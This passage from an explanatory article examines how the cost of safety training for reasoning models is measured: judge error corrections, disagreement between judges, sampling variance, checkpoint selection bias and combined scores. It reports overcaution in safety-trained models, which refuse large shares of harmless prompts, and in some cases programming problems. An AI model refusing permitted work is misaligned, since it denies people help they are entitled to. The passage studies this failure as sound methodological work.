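Here the factor is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a fall of 45 points is measured as 36 points. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags harmful and safe responses equally often.

Solving the first equation for the true rate gives a correction:

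true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the example, (14 − 10)/(90 − 10) recovers the true rate of 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) identifies this formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a classic way to work out how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it for language-model judges and estimating both error rates from responses whose true labels are known.

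In Jiang and colleagues' results, R1-7B's harmful-response rate on StrongReject, as judged by Llama-Guard, fell 17 points after SafeChain training, from 63.6% to 46.6%. If the reconstructed error rates are right, the true rate fell 22.6 points, from about 82% to 59%. The other judges would have measured that same fall as 13.6 points (OpenAI moderation), 13.4 (the HarmBench classifier) or 8.5 (refusal-string matching). The choice of judge could therefore halve the apparent safety gain and double the apparent loss of reasoning accuracy per point of safety gained.

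The correction also magnifies noise. Dividing by 0.8 makes the standard error 1.25 times as large, and for refusal-string matching, whose J is about 0.38, the factor is 2.6. Uncertainty in the judge's error rates adds to this. With 128 harmful responses, Llama-Guard's sensitivity has a 95% interval of about 69% to 84%, even if the responses are treated as independent. When the observed rate is lower than the false-positive rate, the corrected rate is negative. For example, after R1-8B is trained on the control data, its observed rate of 1.9% becomes −0.2%, which is best read as close to zero.

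### When safety training changes the judge's error rates

These calculations assume that the judge makes the same errors on both models. That is doubtful, because safety training changes how a model writes as well as whether it refuses.

Eiras and colleagues tested how much style alone affects safety judges. They had a language model rewrite their 100 responses as bullet points, news or stories, and human annotators confirmed that almost none of the labels changed. On the story versions, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful responses, up from 12%, while its false-positive rate fell from 22% to 14%. ShieldGemma, a Google classifier, missed 70%, up from 50%. Llama Guard 3 moved the other way and produced more false positives.

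On this half-harmful set, the HarmBench classifier would label 55% of the original responses and 39% of the stories as harmful. If the stories came from a safety-trained model, a researcher would see a safety gain of 16 points where there was none. Correcting both figures with the error rates for the original style would increase the false gain to 24 points, with 50% before and 26% after, because the correction divides the gain by 0.66.

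Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this failure for judges that mark answers right or wrong. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for answers by a Google model and 0.38 for answers by a Qwen model. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can reverse the result, and in the biology tests the corrected comparison confidently favored the less accurate model. In simulations with a weak judge and a large difference in J between the models, this correction was worse than leaving the scores alone. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference.

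In SafeChain, the judge's error rate could plausibly differ before and after training. Jiang and colleagues built the dataset by generating five responses to each request and keeping only requests for which Llama-Guard judged all five safe. They then used Llama-Guard to test the models they had trained. If Llama-Guard tends to miss some kind of harmful response, examples could have survived the filter, and the models could have learned to produce more that also passed the test. Llama-Guard might then miss a larger share of harmful responses after training than before, which would exaggerate the safety gain. Testing the models with a second judge that had no part in the filtering would show whether this happened.

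False alarms can have a similar effect. *SARSteer* (2025), which describes a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compared its judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of 186 harmful responses and flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, often because the safe response mentioned a dangerous topic. The paper concludes that its safety gain is, if anything, underestimated. This conclusion holds if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the method. But if the method replaces long, cautious discussions with short refusals, it removes false alarms along with real harm, and the gain may be overestimated.

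Tests that use jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, are especially hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels on 6,442 responses from such tests and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The paper warns that a model can look robust merely because its style leads the judge to miss harm.

The most direct remedy is to have people check a random sample of the flagged responses and a random sample of the unflagged ones, separately for each model. The true rate is then

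flagged share × share of flagged responses that are harmful + unflagged share × share of unflagged responses that are harmful.

In the earlier example, 45 of the 140 flagged responses and 5 of the 860 unflagged ones are harmful, so the overall harmful rate is 5%. This method doesn't assume that the judge behaves the same way for both models. Its weak point is the unflagged group, where harmful responses may be so rare that a sample of 100 contains none.

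### A model that was 98.4% safe and 40% harmful

Xie and colleagues measured safety in two ways and got very different results for one of their models. They used Llama Guard to score responses to JBB-Behaviors (100 prompts), StrongReject (313) and WildJailbreak (250), using greedy decoding, and checked its classifications by hand for false positives. They also used beaver-dam-7b to score responses to 1,000 BeaverTails questions. The table shows harmful-response rates in percent, with the three Llama Guard tests averaged.

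| Model | Llama Guard tests | BeaverTails, beaver-dam-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary model) | 17.2 | 18.6 |
| s1.1-7B (base model) | 61.7 | 55.1 |
| + DirectRefusal, 1,000 examples | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| + DirectRefusal, 10 examples | 10.7 | 5.7 |
| + STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 1.6 | 17.1 |
| + STAR-1, 10 examples | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| + R1-ACT, 959 examples | 1.6 | 40.0 |
| + R1-ACT, 10 examples | 11.6 | 28.8 |

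The two methods roughly agree on the ordinary model, the base model and the DirectRefusal model. They disagree on the model trained on the full R1-ACT data, for which one method gives 98.4% safe responses and the other gives 40.0% harmful responses.

The choice of safety judge changes how much accuracy a model loses per point of safety gained. R1-ACT training lowered average reasoning accuracy by 36.7 points, although the suspicious MMLU-Pro scores make that figure uncertain. R1-ACT lost 0.6 points of accuracy per point of safety gained on the Llama Guard tests and 2.4 on BeaverTails. That is slightly less than DirectRefusal lost on the Llama Guard tests, but more than three times as much on BeaverTails.

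The difference must come from the judges, the prompts or both. It is too large to be chance, since a rate of 40% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of only 1.5 points. Xie and colleagues did not score any set of prompts with both judges, but their other results rule out some explanations.

Missed harm by Llama Guard can't explain the gap by itself. If the true rate were also 40% on the first three tests, Llama Guard would have caught only 4% of the harmful responses, compared with 77% in Jiang and colleagues' comparison. Nor does beaver-dam-7b flag a large share of all responses. It flagged 1.2% of the DirectRefusal model's responses, so its false-positive rate on plain refusals must be about 1% or less. False alarms could explain a 40% rate only if beaver-dam-7b reacted to something particular to the R1-ACT model's responses. That is possible, because a classifier might label the model's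 written assessment of a request as harmful.

Another possible explanation is the prompts. The R1-ACT data train a model to decide whether a request is harmful and to answer if it isn't. On XSTest, the test for over-refusal, the fully trained R1-ACT model answered 81% of the harmless prompts, while the DirectRefusal and STAR-1 models answered about half. If BeaverTails contains many borderline questions, the R1-ACT model may answer more of them. The results for the ten-example version, which was trained only on harmful requests, are consistent with this. Training on the full dataset instead lowered the rate on the Llama Guard tests from 11.6% to 1.6% but raised the BeaverTails rate from 28.8% to 40.0%.

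Willingness to answer can't be the whole explanation, though. The ten-example R1-ACT model answered fewer XSTest prompts than the full DirectRefusal model (44% versus 50%), yet its BeaverTails rate was much higher (28.8% versus 1.2%). Training data may explain part of that difference, since the DirectRefusal questions came from a dataset related to BeaverTails.

The prompts therefore probably account for a good part of the gap, but how much the judge contributes is unknown. Even if the R1-ACT model answers more borderline questions, a judge has to decide whether those answers are harmful, and judges are least reliable on such cases. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language-model judges recognize explicit harm such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Their verdicts also changed when a response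 was paraphrased or translated.

Scoring all 1,663 responses with both judges would do much to settle the question. Reading 100 of the roughly 400 BeaverTails responses that beaver-dam-7b flagged would show what share of the flagged responses are really harmful, with a standard error of at most five percentage points.

### How much judges disagree with each other

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how much of the uncertainty in a safety score comes from the judges. Three language-model judges scored 141 responses by four commercial models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. They scored each response repeatedly, with different wordings of the instructions and at different temperatures. Messing then divided the variance of the average score among these factors.

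| Source of variance | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter than others overall | 43.8 |
| Judges disagree about particular responses | 16.7 |
| Judges react differently to the wording of their instructions | 12.4 |
| Responses differ within a harm category | 20.8 |
| Everything else | 6.3 |

The first three rows all involve the judge and together account for 73% of the variance. This share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge. Variation between repeats of the same judgment accounted for less than half a percent, so running one judge many times would hardly have helped. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% compared with one of each, but required nine times as many judgments.

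These percentages come from only three judges, and 94% of the responses were rated safe. They also apply more to a single score than to a change in scores. If one judge is stricter than another by the same amount for every model, the difference cancels when the same judge scores a model before and after safety training. The difference would not cancel if the judge were stricter toward one version of the model than the other, and Messing's analysis does not estimate that effect. Averaging over judges also does not remove errors they all share.

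Larsen's data show how much two judges can disagree on the same responses. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, both labeled about 35,000 responses from two ordinary chat models. They agreed on 89.1%, but most of the responses were clear refusals. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.62. The table gives the resulting harmful-response rates, in percent.

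| What counts as harmful | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance only | 5.6 | 8.3 |
| Full or partial compliance | 13.0 | 19.6 |

The same responses thus give a rate from 5.6% to 19.6%, depending on the judge and on how the researcher treats partial answers. The treatment of partial answers matters more here than the choice of judge. It could matter even more for safety training that turns full compliance into hedged answers, since the measured gain would be large if partial answers don't count as compliance and zero if they do.

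A judge can also label identical responses differently. Larsen found 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same response five times, and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled the five copies inconsistently for nine of those prompts. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1.0, and a lower setting would probably have made its labels more consistent.

### One response per prompt

Most safety tests collect one response per prompt, though a second might differ. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four ordinary chat models, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the twenty responses did not all get the same label.

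For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the majority label of all twenty responses on 92.5% of prompts. With the temperature fixed, a single response's label matched the majority label of five responses on 98.7% of prompts under greedy decoding and on 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and ten for deployment decisions.

A mismatch on 7.5% of prompts can change the overall rate by much less than 7.5 points, because lucky and unlucky responses largely cancel over hundreds of prompts. A majority label also measures something different from an average rate. If a model had a 30% chance of complying with every request, a test with one response per prompt would find a compliance rate of about 30%, while a majority vote over twenty responses would label almost every prompt safe. An average over all responses better measures how often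 users would receive harmful answers.

Jiang and colleagues reported both greedy and sampled results. The table converts their StrongReject scores to harmful-response rates, in percent.

| Model | Greedy, 310 requests | Sampled, 60 requests | At least one harmful response in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B | 63.6 | 64.7 | 85.0 |
| R1-8B | 53.4 | 52.3 | 81.7 |
| R1-14B | 57.2 | 42.0 | 73.3 |
| R1-32B | 49.5 | 41.3 | 68.3 |
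| R1-70B | 44.7 | 40.0 | 66.7 |
| R1 (full size) | 15.3 | 6.3 | 21.7 |

The first two columns differ in the requests as well as the decoding, so they don't isolate the effect of sampling. The largest gap, 15 points for R1-14B, is about twice its standard error, which is not surprising among the 24 comparisons in the full results. The last column is more informative. R1-8B gave a harmful response about half the time, but someone willing to ask five times would have obtained one for 82% of the requests. Safety training could lower the average rate a good deal, and a persistent user could still get harmful responses to most requests. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, likewise found that models that scored similarly when tested with few responses per prompt could have quite different failure rates under repeated sampling.

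The effect of temperature on safety is less clear. Jiang and colleagues found that R1-7B and R1-8B became less safe as the temperature rose. Larsen's chat models complied least often at the highest temperature, 1.0, possibly because their responses were less coherent.

Broadwater counts gibberish as a failure, whereas a classifier that checks only for harmful content would probably pass it. If safety fine-tuning damaged a model so badly that it often wrote nonsense, the classifier would score the model as safer, and part of the safety tax would be counted as a benefit.

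## Comparing models at equal safety and choosing checkpoints

A training method can have a small safety tax because it does little for safety. When Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B, the safety tax was 7.1 points with SafeChain and 30.9 with DirectRefusal. But the SafeChain model still gave harmful responses to 30.8% of requests, compared with 0.8% for the DirectRefusal model. Showing that SafeChain is the better method would require comparing the two at the same level of safety, for example by stopping DirectRefusal training when the harmful-response rate had fallen to about 30%.

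### Accuracy lost per point of harm removed

Dividing the tax by the fall in the harmful-response rate is a simple way to adjust for the difference in safety. SafeChain lost 7.09/29.6 = 0.24 points of accuracy for each point the rate fell, and DirectRefusal lost 30.91/59.6 = 0.52. These ratios favor SafeChain, but comparing them assumes that every point of safety lowers accuracy by the same amount. If both models lay on a single curve, the first 29.6 points would have lowered accuracy by 0.24 each and the next 30 by 0.79 each. With any method, removing the last harmful responses may lower accuracy the most.

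Mixing two models gives a fairer comparison. A provider could send about half of all requests, chosen at random, to the base model and the rest to the DirectRefusal model. This mixture would match SafeChain's harmful-response rate of 30.8% and have an accuracy of 48.0%. The SafeChain model scored 56.3%, 8.3 points higher, or about 2.2 standard errors if each score comes from a single run. This is moderate evidence that SafeChain is better than the mixture, although stopping DirectRefusal training early might also produce a model that beats it.

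The ratios are also unstable. The table gives them for all three models that Huang and colleagues trained, using GPQA Diamond accuracy.

| Base model | Safety data | Accuracy lost (points) | Harm removed (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 7.1 | 29.6 | 0.24 |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 23.2 | 59.6 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek 32B | SafeChain | 1.0 | 8.6 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek 32B | DirectRefusal | 15.2 | 44.4 | 0.34 |
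| LIMO | SafeChain | 8.1 | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| LIMO | DirectRefusal | 14.6 | 28.3 | 0.52 |

LIMO became slightly more harmful after SafeChain training, so its ratio is negative. A method that raised accuracy by 8.1 points and removed one point of harm would have the same ratio, even though it would be the best in the table rather than the worst. A one-point change on 1,000 questions could also easily be due to chance, and if the harmful-response rate had fallen by a point instead, the ratio would have been +8.1.

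Even when harm falls a lot, all the error in the tax carries over into the ratio. SafeChain's average tax on s1.1-32B has a standard error of 4.5 points, so the 95% interval for its ratio runs from −0.06 to 0.54, which includes DirectRefusal's ratio of 0.52. Weighting each problem equally, instead of each test, changes SafeChain's ratio to 0.18 and DirectRefusal's to 0.62.

### Trade-off curves and the Pareto frontier

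Researchers can use a trade-off curve instead of a ratio to compare methods at equal safety. They train several versions of a model with each method, varying the number of epochs or the mix of training examples, and plot each version's accuracy against its harmful-response rate. They can then choose a harmful-response rate, say 5%, and read off each method's accuracy at that rate.

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. A model off the frontier is a poor choice because another model dominates it. Being on the frontier is a weaker reason to choose a model, especially when few models are compared. In Huang and colleagues' main results, the base model, both safety-trained models and the ordinary Qwen model are all on the frontier.

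Researchers can also fix capability and compare safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) recommend this for the reverse problem, in which fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task weakens its refusals. They argue that researchers should choose training settings by accuracy on the task and then compare safety, because arbitrary settings make studies hard to compare. When they fine-tuned four small models for five epochs, harmful responses generally became more common in the first two epochs and less common later. Researchers who stopped at different epochs could therefore have reached different conclusions about the same training.

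### Safety training with LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that limits how a model's weights can change. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

Here B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a scaling constant. Training changes only B and A. With r = 1, adapting a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix requires training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

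Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* that this restriction suits safety training. Earlier work suggests that one or a few directions in a model's internal activity largely control whether it refuses. Full fine-tuning changes the weights in many more directions, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the unnecessary changes damage reasoning.

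They trained DeepSeek's R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B on DirectRefusal, using full fine-tuning for five epochs and LoRA for ten. They saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, after every epoch and tested each one. The reasoning tests were AIME24, GPQA and two programming tests, with eight sampled answers per question and a limit of 32,768 tokens. To measure safety, they used Llama Guard 3 to judge one greedy response to each of the 310 StrongReject requests.

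Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but less accurate. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their accuracy close to that of the base models. The best R1-7B checkpoints beat the base model on all four reasoning tests. R1-14B lost a little accuracy, mainly on AIME24 and the programming tests.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's test is better than most because it uses eight answers per question and a generous token limit. But they used the same scores to choose the best checkpoints and to report how well those checkpoints performed.

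### The best of ten equal checkpoints

Suppose ten checkpoints have the same true accuracy, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error s. The probability that all ten errors are below x standard errors is Φ(x)¹⁰, so the largest error has a median of 1.50s. Its mean is 1.54s, so a researcher who reports the best of the ten scores will overstate the model's accuracy by about 1.5s on average.

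On AIME24, the standard deviation between runs is typically 5 points, so an average of eight runs has a standard error of 5/√8 = 1.8 points. If ten checkpoints are equally accurate, the highest-scoring one will score about 2.7 points above its true accuracy. The table gives this overestimate, in points, for other cases.

| Checkpoints | 1 run each | 8 runs each | 32 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
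| 5 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The base model has only one score, so it gets no such advantage. If the ten checkpoints are exactly as accurate as the base model, each of the eleven scores is equally likely to be the highest, so at least one checkpoint will beat the base model with probability 10/11. Beating it on all four reasoning tests is also weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. With independent errors and no true change in accuracy, this will happen 68% of the time if a different checkpoint may win each test, and 33% of the time if one checkpoint has to win all four.

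Selection also distorts the Pareto frontier. Suppose the ten checkpoints are equally accurate but differ in safety. The true frontier is then a single point, the safest checkpoint, because accepting more harm gains no accuracy. A researcher who draws the frontier from measured accuracy, moving from the safest checkpoint to the least safe, will add a checkpoint whenever it scores higher than all the ones before it. On average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.9 checkpoints will be on this frontier. With eight runs of AIME24, measured accuracy will rise along it by an average of 2.7 points, so the plot will falsely appear to show a trade-off between safety and reasoning.

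Real checkpoints are not equally good, and the bias shrinks as the true differences between them grow. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse, and it affects any ranking of noisy scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that it inflated the scores of the top-ranked models on 14 benchmarks by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On the programming test SWE-bench Verified, they estimated that the two leading scores, both 79.2%, were 0.9 points too high.

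### How to choose a checkpoint without bias

As with temperatures, researchers can remove the bias by choosing a checkpoint on AIME25 and reporting its score on AIME24, because errors in the AIME24 scores then can't affect the choice. Rerunning the chosen checkpoint on AIME24 with new seeds removes only the luck of the first runs, since the checkpoint may still happen to suit those thirty problems.

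Xu and colleagues tested a statistical correction for the bias. The correction repeatedly draws a random sample of the tasks, ranks the models again, and measures how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on the full test. To check it, they ranked models on one half of a benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half, using 200 random splits. The top-ranked model's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. The correction needs only the results for each task, so researchers could apply it to checkpoints they have already tested.

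A fresh test can be small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems that repeatedly propose new instructions for a language model and keep the ones that score best. With the smallest selection sets, the reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average. Scoring only the first and last instructions on 64 separate items gave an unbiased estimate of the gain. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the reported scores of winning set-ups were consistently biased upward across 11 open models.

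Researchers can also decide in advance how they will choose a checkpoint. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of training models to refuse requests for political persuasion, compares methods after the same number of epochs whenever possible and does not pick a separate best epoch for each.

Choosing checkpoints by safety would suit measurements of the safety tax better than choosing them by number of epochs, because equal numbers of epochs do not guarantee equal safety. For example, researchers could take each training method's first checkpoint with a harmful-response rate below 5% and report its accuracy. Errors in the accuracy scores would not affect the choice, and the chosen checkpoints would be about equally safe. The researchers would need to measure the harmful-response rate again on new requests, because the rule favors checkpoints whose first measurement was low by chance.

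### What remains of the LoRA result

The winner's curse weakens the claim that LoRA safety training improved R1-7B's reasoning. Selection alone could produce a gain of two or three points on AIME24, and wins on all four tests could easily be due to chance. R1-14B's losses are more credible because selection makes losses look smaller. If even the best checkpoints scored below the base model, the typical checkpoint probably lost more.

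LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning is the best-supported result. Choosing from ten LoRA checkpoints and five full fine-tuning checkpoints would favor LoRA by only about 0.7 points on AIME24. LoRA also did better in all three models and on all four reasoning tests, a consistent pattern that checkpoint selection is unlikely to explain.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's finer comparisons are less certain. They report that r = 1 gives a better frontier than higher values, especially on AIME24, and that changing the middle layers works better than changing early or late ones. But even if two configurations are equally good, the difference between the best of ten scores for each has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on AIME24. A gap of less than about 3 points between two AIME24 frontiers is therefore weak evidence that one configuration is better.

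LoRA does not always protect reasoning. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) used LoRA to train four reasoning models, including R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B, on SafeChain data. Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 fell by about 20%, even though the training included extra reasoning examples.

The choice of data may explain the difference. In a theoretical analysis, Xue and Mirzasoleiman conclude that LoRA works well only when the new task requires a simple change to the weights. Repeating one stock refusal is probably a simpler change than imitating SafeChain's long and varied responses. Nobody seems to have compared the two datasets under the same LoRA settings, so this explanation remains a guess.

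### Testing again and training again

Sampling eight answers per question does not show how much the result would change if researchers repeated the training with another random seed. Ten checkpoints from one training run do not show this either, since each continues from the one before. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention no repeated training runs.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured the two kinds of variation separately by testing one fine-tuned model five times and fine-tuning five copies with different seeds. They trained on harmless instructions, so they were studying the loss of safety rather than safety training. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful responses to 73% of requests after training with one seed and 82% with another. These figures include some sampling noise because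 the models ran at a temperature of 0.7. The copies also differed under greedy decoding, where Fraser and colleagues attribute the variation to training alone.

*Safety for Whom?* repeats safety training itself, though with only two seeds. It compares three mixtures of training data on Qwen3-8B for up to twelve epochs each. Across 35 comparisons between the seeds, the largest differences were 2.3 points in the harmful-response rate and 8.0 points in over-refusal on XSTest. After the final epoch, the two seeds differed in over-refusal by 3.2 points for one mixture and 0.4 for each of the others.

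Two seeds are too few for a good estimate of the variation, and the study did not test reasoning, so it does not show how much the safety tax itself varies. If two methods are each trained once, a difference of a few points in over-refusal could easily be due to the seed.

When repeated training takes too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating the variation between runs from the variation in scores among the last few checkpoints of one run. Researchers who save every epoch already have these scores. In safety training, though, the estimate could be too large if the model is still changing from one epoch to the next, or too small if all the checkpoints share the effects of one unusual seed.

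### Refusing harmless requests

Mathematics tests mostly miss over-refusal, because a geometry problem does not look like a harmful request. A model could keep all its mathematical ability and still refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer.

A clear example comes from In and colleagues, who used their own dataset, AltTrain. Its chains of thought first restate the request, then assess whether it is harmful, and then either refuse or solve the problem. The researchers varied the number of harmless examples in the training data. The table gives their results for R1-7B in percent, with reasoning scores averaged over three mathematics tests and one programming test.

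| Training data | Harmful responses | Over-refusal (XSTest) | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.2 | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| No harmless examples | 2.3 | 84.4 | 69.8 |
| 10 harmless examples | 5.6 | 78.0 | 69.8 |
| 50 harmless examples | 11.2 | 51.6 | 70.7 |
| 100 harmless examples | 14.3 | 31.6 | 69.5 |
| 500 harmless examples | 73.4 | 2.0 | 68.0 |

The version trained with no harmless examples did very well on harm and reasoning, but it refused 84% of XSTest's harmless prompts. It reduced harm by 80 points and lost 2.8 points of accuracy, a ratio of 0.04. Among the trained versions, reasoning accuracy varied by less than three points, while over-refusal varied by 82. Over-refusal was the main drawback of this safety training, and a safety tax measured on mathematics and programming would not include it.

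More training data can ease the trade-off between harm and over-refusal. When In and colleagues enlarged the full dataset from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 2.4%, and harmful responses fell from 14.3% to 10.4%. Reasoning accuracy rose by one point, which could be noise.

Severe over-refusal can also lower reasoning scores. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that their fully fine-tuned models often refused programming problems. The standard testing software hid these refusals by starting each response with a sentence that introduced a program, which pushed the model to write code. That sentence also made the base models skip their chain of thought. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the sentence, and they suspect it explains why R1-7B's programming score rose after safety training in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

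Sun and colleagues compared several safety-trained models on false refusals and safety. In the table, the false-refusal rate is averaged over three sets of harmless prompts, and the safety score is the average share of safe responses on WildJailbreak and StrongReject. Both are in percent. RealSafe-R1 is another safety-trained version of an R1 model.

| Model | False refusals | Safety | Harmonic mean |
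|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.7 | 51.7 | 67.0 |
| SafeChain | 2.0 | 59.3 | 73.9 |
| R1-ACT | 49.3 | 78.8 | 61.7 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0 | 94.3 | 76.9 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7 | 97.1 | 51.4 |
| SAVeR² without harmless data | 47.7 | 99.0 | 68.4 |
| SAVeR² with harmless data | 22.3 | 96.1 | 85.9 |

SafeChain refused only 2% of harmless prompts but responded safely to only 59% of harmful ones. RealSafe-R1 responded safely to 97% of harmful prompts but refused 65% of harmless ones. Neither model is better on both measures, so the choice depends on the use. The refusal rates on harmless prompts exaggerate the problem for ordinary users, since many of those prompts were written to resemble harmful requests.

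Some of the models are worse than others for any use. RealSafe-R1 is less safe than SAVeR² without harmless data and refuses more harmless prompts. R1-ACT is worse than STAR-1 on both measures, and STAR-1 is worse on both than SAVeR² with harmless data. Only SafeChain and the two SAVeR² models are on the Pareto frontier.

### What a combined score can hide

The last column of the table combines safety with the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse. Sun and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which for two scores S and C is

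H = 2SC/(S + C).

It is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average is, so a model cannot score well by excelling on one measure and failing on the other. A model that refused everything would score zero.

Sun and colleagues also use the harmonic mean to combine safety with general capability, but it works less well there. They tested eight versions of R1-7B, including the base model, and ranking them by harmonic mean gives the same order as ranking them by safety alone. Safety ranged from 44% to 93% and capability only from 60% to 66%, so differences in safety determined the ranking. The version trained with Alpha-align, a reinforcement learning method, had a harmonic mean of 63.6 against the base model's 52.7, although it solved three fewer AIME24 problems and had the lowest average capability of the eight.

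The formula also determines how much capability a point of safety is worth. A small gain in S raises H as much as a gain (C/S)² times as large in C. For the base model, with S = 44.0 and C = 65.5, a point of safety is worth 2.2 points of capability. For the SAVeR² model, with S = 92.8 and C = 64.8, it is worth about half a point. These rates follow from the formula and the scores, and nobody chose them to reflect what users need. A model as safe as the SAVeR² version could lose 29 points of capability, falling from 65.5% to 36.8%, and still tie with the base model.

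*MoMHa* (2026), which compares ways of improving the software around a language model, uses another summary, the hypervolume. With two measures, this is the area that a set of models dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. Unlike the harmonic mean, it can summarize a whole frontier in one number. But if the reference point is zero on both measures, the hypervolume of a single model is S × C, which again ranks the Alpha-align version well above the base model. Lucky checkpoints that inflate the frontier also inflate its hypervolume.

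A developer with minimum requirements does not need an exchange rate. Suppose a product must respond safely to at least 95% of harmful prompts and may refuse at most 25% of harmless ones. Of the seven models in the table, only SAVeR² with harmless data qualifies. If several models qualified, the developer could choose the one with the smallest safety tax.

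## What published safety-tax results support when read together

Several groups have fine-tuned the same DeepSeek models on the same safety data and tested them on AIME24, so readers can check whether a drop in accuracy found by one group recurs in another's tests. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset of that name and compared it with SafeChain. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on both datasets to compare them with its own reinforcement learning method. Sun and colleagues also tested STAR-1, and In and colleagues tested both datasets.

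### The same training data in different papers

The table shows how many more or fewer of the thirty AIME24 problems each R1 model solved after safety training. Fractions come from averaging over runs, and a dash means the study did not test that model size.

| Safety data | Study | 1.5B | 7B | 8B | 14B | 32B | Runs | Temperature | Length limit (tokens) | Safety judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
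| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | Wang, Tu and colleagues | −5 | +1 | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | Not in main text | Llama-Guard |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | In and colleagues | −2 | −8 | −2 | −1 | +4 | 1 | 0 | 8,000 | Vote of three language models |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | – | −1.6 | −2.1 | – | – | 16 | Not stated | Not stated | Llama Guard 3 |
| STAR-1 | Wang, Tu and colleagues | −2 | −2 | 0 | +1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | Not in main text | Llama-Guard |
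| STAR-1 | In and colleagues | +1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | +3 | 1 | 0 | 8,000 | Vote of three language models |
| STAR-1 | Sun and colleagues | −2 | −1 | – | −1 | – | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Llama-Guard |
| STAR-1 | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | – | −0.9 | +0.8 | – | – | 16 | Not stated | Not stated | Llama Guard 3 |

Sun and colleagues' AIME24 scores all correspond to whole numbers of problems solved, which is consistent with a single run. In Jiang and colleagues' single greedy runs, the 7B model solved two fewer problems after training on SafeChain, and the 8B model solved eight more.

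The results for SafeChain on R1-7B range from a loss of eight problems (43.3% to 16.7%) to a gain of one. In and colleagues also found that the same data raised the 32B model's score from 46.7% to 60.0%. Taken at face value, the eight-problem loss and the 32B gain mean that SafeChain makes a small model much worse and a large one better.

The STAR-1 rows suggest another explanation for the 32B result. In and colleagues tested the models that Wang, Tu and colleagues had published, so both groups measured the same weights. Wang, Tu and colleagues found that the 32B model solved 22 problems before safety training and 20 after it. In and colleagues found 14 before and 17 after. Their scores were eight problems lower for the base model but only three lower for the safety-trained one, so they measured a gain of three instead of a loss of two.

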